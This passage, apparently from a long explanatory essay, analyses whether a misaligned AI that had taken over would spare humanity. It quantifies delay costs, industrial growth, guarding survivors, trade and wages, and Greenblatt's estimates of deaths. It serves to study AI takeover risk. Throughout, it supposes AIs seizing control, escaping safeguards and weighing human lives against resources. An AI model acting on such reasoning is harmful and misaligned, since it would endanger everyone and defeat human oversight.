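Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to a delay of about two days to five years, which includes his guess of a month. Greenblatt's billionth would also cover a month's delay, which would take up only a sixtieth of it. His trillionth for uploads would allow a pause of about two days to scan everyone's brain.

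The same method shows why time matters more than light to an AI that wants to settle the universe. Ord puts the total output of all the stars in the reachable universe at 4×10⁴⁶ watts. Giving up Earth's sunlight forever would reduce this by as much as a delay of less than a trillionth of a second. Giving people the whole Sun would equal a delay of about 1.6 milliseconds (own calculations).

By contrast, an AI that never left the solar system would lose more by leaving people their sunlight than by waiting a month for them. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so losing a month of its full output would waste about one part in 60 billion of the light still to come. Leaving Earth its share of sunlight for all that time would use up one part in 2.2 billion, about 27 times as much (own calculations).

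Ord's figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. He notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that his limits may not apply if the model is wrong. The figures depend much less on the speed of the AI's spacecraft. Slower spacecraft reach fewer galaxies, but a given delay puts about the same fraction of those galaxies out of reach at any speed of at least 2% of the speed of light.

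A month's delay would still lose an AI about a quarter of a galaxy, which might contain 25 billion stars, or three for every person alive (own calculation). In *The precipice* (2020), Ord argued that for humanity's own future the relative loss is what matters, and that it gives no reason to rush. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. An AI might therefore pause to improve its probes anyway, in which case some of the delay from sparing people would overlap with that pause.

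*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that an indifferent AI would have no reason to accept even this small loss.

### How long the delay would be

The length of the delay depends on how fast an automated economy grows. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated this growth rate from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If robots could replace all workers and the economy put its output into building more factories and robots, production would double about once a year with 2017 production methods. *The industrial explosion* similarly argues that robot factories using present technology could copy themselves about once a year.

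Supplying people would slow this growth by taking some of the output. Suppose an industry starts with output *K*₀ and would double in time *T* if it reinvested everything, but people take a fixed amount *c*. As the industry grows, that amount becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total, and the industry ends up behind by a fixed time:

$$D = T \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - c/K_0}$$

Bare survival for 8.3 billion people takes about 2.3 terawatts, and the world now uses 20. If energy is a fair measure of output and the industry's doubling time *T* is one year, supporting everyone would cause a delay *D* of about two months. Supporting 10 million people would delay the industry by less than two hours. If the industry doubled every month, supporting everyone would delay it by about five days (own calculations).

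Shelters would take more time. If they needed as much material per person as everything people have built so far, about 130 tonnes, today's industry would take about 11 years to supply it. An industry 64 times as large would take two months (own calculation). An AI that needed to house everyone in shelters would therefore do better to build them after industry had grown, but before the climate became deadly.

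Protecting the climate could cause a much longer delay. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double, because it would have to build more solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Industry could double about six times before its waste heat became a serious danger. Those doublings would take 12 years instead of six, and an AI would lose slightly more than a billionth of the reachable universe through the six-year delay (own calculations). This is outside Christiano's range and above Greenblatt's estimate.

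To keep the delay under a month, each of the six doublings could take at most five days longer with clean industry than with dirty industry (own calculation). Christiano and Greenblatt may expect clean energy to slow growth less than Binder does, or expect growth to be much faster. Binder's figures deliberately assume no new technology, and he expects AIs to transform production within a few doublings. If dirty industry doubled every month and clean industry every two months, the delay would be six months. An AI could shorten the delay by burning fossil fuels for the first few doublings and then switching. The estimates of about a month are plausible for an AI with technology well beyond today's, but they don't follow from figures for present industry.

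### Moving industry into space

The limit on Earth's heat matters less if an AI can soon get more power from space. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how quickly machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. Their plan starts with 1 km² of solar panels on the planet. The panels turn a third of the light that falls on them into usable energy, and a tenth of that energy is used to launch material into space. Half of the material is suitable for new collectors, which take five years to build and put in orbit. The new collectors send energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

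Their assumptions also give a rough date for when space power would overtake power on Earth. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the first square kilometre supplies about 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that lifts 33 kilograms of material a second, enough for about 134 km² of new collectors a year, which start working five years later. A simple simulation with these numbers gives the following times (own calculations; it takes about 35 years to use up Mercury, slightly longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's version):

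| Power from the collectors | Years after the start |
|---|---|
| As much as the world uses now (20 terawatts) | 11 |
| The most new heat that Earth's climate could safely take (1,300 terawatts) | 16 |
| As much as all the sunlight reaching Earth | 20 |

Industry on Earth that doubled every year would reach the 1,300-terawatt limit after six years, so an AI might have to wait about ten more before it could get as much power from space. The wait depends mainly on the five years it takes to make a collector. If this took one year, the collectors would pass 1,300 terawatts after about four years, before industry on Earth reached its limit. Starting with 1,000 km² of panels instead of 1 km² would also cut the time the collectors need to reach 1,300 terawatts, from 16 years to about eight (own calculations).

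After the first few rounds of building, the simulated collectors double every eight or nine months, faster than Binder's factories on Earth. An AI would then have good reason to move its growth to space early, and the limit on Earth would delay it less. But Armstrong and Sandberg mostly count energy and material, and assume machines can do all the mining and manufacturing by themselves. An AI that had to keep sending chips and spare parts from Earth would grow more slowly.

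An AI that wanted to settle other galaxies would need a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun in any case. In Armstrong and Sandberg's most demanding case with small probes, launching them to every galaxy within range would take all of the Sun's output for about six hours. With only the sunlight that reaches Earth, the same launches would take about 1.5 million years (own calculation). Overheating Earth could help such an AI get started, but the launches would need far more power than Earth could provide.

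### Impatience, races and goals tied to Earth

A month's delay is a tiny loss only to a patient AI. An AI that discounts the future values a result less the longer it must wait. At a discount rate of *r* per year, a delay of *D* years reduces the total value by 1 − e^(−*rD*), or roughly *rD* when the delay is short. At a rate of 5%, a month's delay loses 0.4% of the value, about 250 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach (own calculation).

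Greenblatt says that very slight concern for people might not protect them if the AI valued avoiding a month's delay at much more than a millionth of what it stood to gain. A discount rate of about 0.001% a year would put the value at about a millionth (own calculation). He adds that impatience makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a universe it would have to wait for, and more reason to accept a deal with people now.

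Competition between AIs could make a short delay expensive even if they were all patient. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every year, and one of them loses a month by protecting people. It then has 2^(−1/12), or 94%, of its rival's capacity, and it stays that far behind for as long as both keep doubling at the same rate. If they eventually divide all resources in proportion to capacity, it gets 48.6% instead of 50%. The loss of 1.4% of the total is nearly 900 million times what a month costs an AI with no rivals (own calculations). The table shows how the result changes with the speed of growth:

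| Doubling time | Capacity after losing a month, compared with the rival's | Share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 97% | 49.3% |
| 1 year | 94% | 48.6% |
| 3 months | 79% | 44.3% |
| 1 month | 50% | 33.3% |

Faster growth therefore has opposite effects on a lone AI and on one in a race. It shortens the delay that people cause, but each day of delay does more damage to an AI with a rival. If the AIs fought instead of dividing resources in proportion, even a gap of 6% might decide which one got everything.

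Refusing to burn fossil fuels would be a bigger handicap in a race than losing a month. With Binder's doubling times, the side that refused would have an eighth of its rival's capacity after six years (own calculation).

The two AIs could avoid this loss if both agreed to wait. Their shares would stay equal, and each would lose only one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt considers races a danger only if the AIs can't coordinate. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on his post added that AIs that can reach agreements might divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

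The calculations also change if an AI's goals concern Earth specifically. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn this planet into a giant data centre. Power from Mercury could not replace power used here. If the AI would otherwise run its computers at 88,000 terawatts, the level that could cause Earth to lose its oceans, staying within 1,300 terawatts would mean giving up about 98.5% of its computing (own calculation).

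### Guarding people

Survivors might build another superintelligence, so an AI that spared people would probably have to watch them. Soares argues that removing these "clever antagonists" sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that could stop them from creating a rival even while they tried to undermine the system.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. Supporting them would take little compared with a person's metabolic needs, and even less compared with a trillionth of the AI's resources. The guards could also run people's habitat and its machinery, using the same technology as the rest of the AI's society.

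A rough calculation supports him if the AI controls the Sun's output. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Five guards as efficient as a brain would use 100 watts, about as much as the person they were watching. If each guard instead needed a kilowatt, roughly what a powerful AI chip draws today, three guards for each of 8.3 billion people would use 25 terawatts. A trillionth of the Sun's output is 380 terawatts, or about 46 kilowatts per person, which would leave plenty for robots and sensors (own calculations).

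The same guards would use far too much power for an AI that had only just taken over, since 25 terawatts is more than the whole world uses now. Christiano similarly says that a weak AI might kill many people because it had no other reliable way to make sure they weren't a threat. A commenter suggested that an AI could destroy people's technology instead, since billions of people without computers could not soon build a rival. But the commenter acknowledged that most people depend on a global supply chain and might die anyway.

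An AI would also have to consider the chance that its guards failed. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion. But if that trouble meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would give an AI an expected loss about 60 times that of a month's delay (own calculation). The risk would have to be below one in 60 billion for the expected loss to be smaller than the delay's.

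Killing people carries risks too, because the attempt could fail or provoke resistance. The danger from survivors would also shrink as the AI spread beyond Earth. A rival built on Earth centuries later would start with one planet, and it could not catch probes that had already left at close to the speed of light.

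## Whether trade or slight concern would secure the share

An AI would give up so little by sparing people that they might not need to offer it much in return. Their work could be worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. If it weren't, the AI might still care about them just enough to accept the loss.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

A worker can be worth hiring even to someone who does every job better. Economists explain this with comparative advantage. A country has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other products to make it than its trading partner would. In the essay that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

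| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 (own calculation). Sylvania therefore makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns. Sylvania then trades 15 hot dogs for 30 buns, and each country gets the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted with less work.

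Yudkowsky objects that this arithmetic assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, enough to make fewer than two hot dogs. If Freedonia instead took Sylvania's land and filled it with machines that work as fast as its own people, the machines would make 75 hot dogs in the 45 hours that the Sylvanians worked (own illustration). Trading is better for Freedonia than ignoring Sylvania, but taking the land is better still. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans in the Americas, to whom Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land.

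### When a worker is worth the land

An AI interested only in output would keep a worker if the work were worth more than the resources needed to keep that person alive. It would value those resources at whatever it could gain by using them for something else.

The areas calculated earlier give a rough idea of how productive a person would have to be to secure their share through trade. The 700 m² of farmland that feeds one person could instead hold solar panels supplying about 7 kilowatts, enough to run seven powerful AI chips day and night. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would therefore have to produce more in an hour than one of those chips produces in about 31 hours. In a sealed habitat with microbial food, where a person needs about 1.6 kilowatts, the figure falls to about seven hours (own calculations). It would rise if AIs learned to do the same work with less energy. Many people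 could meet this standard against today's AIs, but few would probably meet it against a superintelligence.

People kept horses for their work until motor vehicles replaced them. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay by Noah Smith, explains that the main problem with keeping horses was that they needed urban land for stables and people's time, both of which had become more valuable for other purposes. Food was less of a problem because calories were getting cheaper.

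Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that cows have fared better so far partly because people can't yet turn a cow's parts into anything more useful than a cow. If people learn to grow meat without cows, the number of cows might collapse too. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

### Wages when AIs can do every job

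In an essay first published in March 2024, Smith argued that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AIs became better at all of them. His main reason is that computing power is limited and people can work without it.

Smith gives the example of an AI that could use a certain amount of computing power to produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same time. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn elsewhere, which is less than $200 (own calculation). He thinks this remains true however cheap computing becomes, because a richer society would find more valuable things for its AIs to do.

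The argument depends on a limit that applies to AIs but not to people, and Smith acknowledges that energy limits both. If more energy were all it took to produce more computing power, he writes, starving people to make more AI could make economic sense. He doubts this will happen because other things also limit the supply of chips. For example, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. He also expects most governments to stop AI from using up the energy people need. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that the real economic danger was AI taking too much land and energy. He supported legal limits on data centres' use of both.

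An AI that had escaped human control could get around both safeguards. No government could limit its energy use, and it could build its own chip factories. Once those factories produced enough chips, land and energy, which people need to live, would become the main limits on its growth.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. His analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI considers AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He describes the economy's output *Y* with a standard formula:

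$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add:

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = aA\,L^{a-1}K^{b}W^{c}$$

AIs that can do every job count as labour. If labour and capital both become *m* times as large while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of *m*^(−*c*). If *c* is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a millionfold, wages would fall to a quarter of their old level, and technology would have to become four times as productive to prevent this (own illustration).

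Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, perhaps raise them, but not forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As progress slows, he expects growing numbers of AIs to push wages down towards the lowest amount that can sustain a worker. If all workers were human, starvation would stop the fall by reducing the number of workers, which would raise wages. But AIs could keep working for less than the cost of a person's food, so wages could fall below human subsistence and stay there.

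Barnett guesses there is about a one-in-three chance of this happening within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He allows for the possibility that laws will protect human jobs and that some customers will prefer to hire humans.

Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that wages could fall too low to live on if AIs compete with people for land and energy. They differ mainly over whether something, such as the difficulty of making chips, will keep that competition from becoming severe.

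Other writers have questioned how much comparative advantage guarantees. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* replies to Smith that the theory's simplifying assumptions break down in conditions very different from those it was made for. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* accepts that some human work will remain valuable, but says the theory doesn't predict how many jobs there will be or how well they will pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares future workers to today's horses, which people keep mostly for entertainment and in much smaller numbers than before.

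### Living on property instead of wages

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, but think most people will become much richer through investments, rent and government payments. They point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They calculate that if the American economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the government could pay everyone a pension of over $150,000 a year from the age of 18.

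Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people who own almost nothing might starve, though they consider this unlikely in rich democracies. They have a stake in the matter, since their company's stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

Their prediction depends on AIs, or the people who control them, continuing to honour property rights and pay taxes. Smith thinks it is worth worrying that AIs will demand ownership of their own means of production. An AI that had taken control could ignore people's shares and land titles, so ownership would protect people only if the AI chose to respect it.

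People might also be valuable for something other than their labour. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman objects that Soares leaves out what people might be worth to an AI for trade and science. An AI could learn a lot by studying the only civilisation it knew. But it might need only a small group for this, and people's scientific value could fall as it learned more about them.

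### How little concern would be enough

Soares notes that the horses still around after they stopped being useful are there because some people like them. An AI might keep people for a similar reason. If *w*, the weight it gives to human survival, is above zero, it spares people when

$$w > V(R) - V\big((1-s)R\big)$$

The right-hand side is the value the AI loses by leaving people their share *s* of its resources *R*. If sparing people also causes a delay, the AI has to add the loss from the delay.

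The less an AI would lose by waiting, the less it would have to value human survival in order to wait. A month's delay would lose a patient AI about one part in 60 billion of the universe it could reach. If that AI valued human survival at a billionth of everything it could gain, that value would be about 60 times the loss. In a race with an equally powerful AI, a month's delay could lose it 1.4% of everything, so it would have to value human survival almost a billion times as much as an AI with no rivals would need to (own calculations).

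Christiano compares these amounts with what people spend on things they hardly care about. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and the same share of a $50,000 income is five millionths of a cent (own calculation). He says most people and societies would spend much more than a trillionth on many goals, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

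### Why an AI might care slightly

Developers train language models on human writing, so some human values might persist in an otherwise badly misaligned AI. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects one of these values to be respect for the boundaries of other beings. An AI with this value would leave existing people alone, though it wouldn't create people if there were none. It would treat intelligent octopuses the same way. The commenter thinks this respect could last even if the AI designed more single-minded successors, because it wouldn't want them to do things it found offensive.

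Christiano argues more broadly that AIs will acquire their preferences in a messy way, and that an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it in many ways. He knows of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would justify strong confidence that it wouldn't care at all. He finds it plausible that the chance of some concern is as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

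An AI might also spare people because others would reward it for doing so. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions that the AI might eventually meet aliens who could reward it for having kept people alive. If the aliens had as many galaxies as the AI, they could compensate it for a month's delay by giving it one part in 60 billion of them, or about a quarter of a galaxy (own calculation).

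Greenblatt and Christiano also consider acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting how others would respond. People elsewhere who kept control of their AIs could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a war against humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people. Greenblatt thinks this could work even if only a tiny fraction of civilisations were willing to spend resources on it, but the AI would have to care about such deals, and he says it isn't obvious that it would.

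Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think people have this in mind when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone. Christiano takes seriously a proposal for cooperating with distant civilisations that has always looked like "mumbojumbo" to Soares.

### How slight concern could fail

An AI could have a small preference for human survival and never act on it. Yudkowsky uses the example of a billionaire to show that there are far more possible small causes than even a very rich agent could support. Greenblatt adds that people and organisations rarely do well at pursuing tiny goals that need few resources and differ from their other work, partly because each one takes effort to organise. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, but that it might also never get around to sparing people.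 Humanity would be hard to overlook, though, because an AI taking over Earth would have to deal with people anyway.

A slight preference also doesn't necessarily lead an AI to set aside even a slight share of its resources. Someone who mildly enjoys draughts but loves chess may spend every evening playing chess. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. Killing all 8.3 billion people would lose this AI as much value as 8.3 million stars provide, while a month's delay would put about 25 billion stars out of its reach. It would therefore delay its expansion by at most about a quarter of an hour to avoid killing everyone (own calculations), although the reader thought it would slow down to spare people.

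That AI puts a fixed value on each life, so its concern protects people less as the rewards of expansion grow. An AI that set aside a billionth of whatever it had would accept the month's delay whether it could reach a thousand galaxies or 20 billion. Christiano's examples of human generosity suggest that people often behave more like the second AI, giving away a fraction of their income without comparing every gift with the best possible use of the money. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would do the same.

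The object of an AI's concern may matter more than its strength, since an AI could care about something other than the people now alive. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expects it to build an improved version instead of keeping the originals. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but would change it deeply if they could, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI trained to please people might create simple simulated humans who constantly praised its work. An AI that gave weight to what people want would not make such replacements, since most people don't want an AI to replace them.

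Developers can't count on deliberately giving an AI the right kind of concern. Soares believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". The reader who imagined the AI with a fixed value for each life adds that if developers made an AI care about actual people, it probably wouldn't take over. An AI that had taken over would therefore be less likely than other AIs to have this concern.

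This reasoning is stronger against concern that developers try to instil than against concern that arises by accident. Many people care about whales, although evolution didn't select for that. Training could likewise produce slight concern for people as a side effect, but it could also produce a slight preference for harming them or changing them against their will.

### Thousands or billions

An AI that cared only about preserving the human species might need to keep no more than 40,000 people alive, the highest genetic estimate given earlier. A group that small would also be easier to guard and house than billions.

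A simple model shows how the number could depend on the strength of the AI's concern. Suppose the AI gets value *w* ln *N* from keeping *N* people alive, so that every doubling of the population adds the same amount, and each person takes up a fraction *c* of its resources. If value is otherwise proportional to resources, the AI keeps adding people until one more would take up more than they are worth to it:

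$$\frac{w}{N} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{w}{c}$$

Orbital habitats for 8.3 billion people would use about 1×10⁻¹² of the Sun's output, or 1.2×10⁻²² per person. An AI that wanted only the Sun's output would keep everyone alive if *w* were 10⁻¹², and about 8,300 people if *w* were a million times smaller (own calculations). The model leaves out the delay that building shelters would cause and the fixed needs of a habitat, which could mean that such a small group needs far more resources per person.

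The result changes if the AI respects each existing person separately. If it values every life equally, and every person needs the same resources, then it spares everyone as long as one life is worth more to it than the resources that person needs. Respect for existing people would therefore protect billions more reliably than a wish to preserve the species. Both count as slight concern, and people who predict that an AI would "keep humans around" often don't say which they mean.

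### Greenblatt's estimates

In the 2025 notes that Redwood Research published, Greenblatt tries to combine many of these considerations into probabilities. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, locked in a race or don't act sensibly on their own preferences. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to a 70% chance that small motives exist and are enough.

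He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care a lot more about human survival, giving it a weight of over a thousandth, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles. Some AIs might also not want a rapid industrial expansion. After allowing for both possibilities, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

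Small motives do less to prevent other causes of death. An AI might kill people to make its takeover more likely to succeed, or because it wanted them dead. The table shows his guesses for each cause:

| Cause | Effect short of certain extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or do something equally bad to them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
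| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The extinction risks add up to a little under 25%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly another 25%. In expectation, about half of everyone alive would die, or some 4 billion people (own calculation).

These numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed an AI takeover or tested how a superintelligence treats people it no longer needs. Greenblatt says he ran out of time to explain in detail why AIs might have small motives to keep people alive, although his 85% estimate for this has a large effect on the result.

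Christiano says an AI takeover is "reasonably likely" to involve billions of deaths and puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over, but elsewhere in the discussion lowered this to about a third and to 20%.

The reader who replied to Greenblatt accepted the structure of his argument but put the chance that AIs would care even slightly no higher than 10% to 15%. The reader gave about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans elsewhere who had solved alignment, and 5% to 10% to payment by aliens. The reader thought most aliens would be satisfied with a trillion happy beings somewhere else and wouldn't specifically mind the loss of humans. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% and keeping his other numbers lowers the chance that small motives exist and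 are enough from about 70% to 12% (own calculation).
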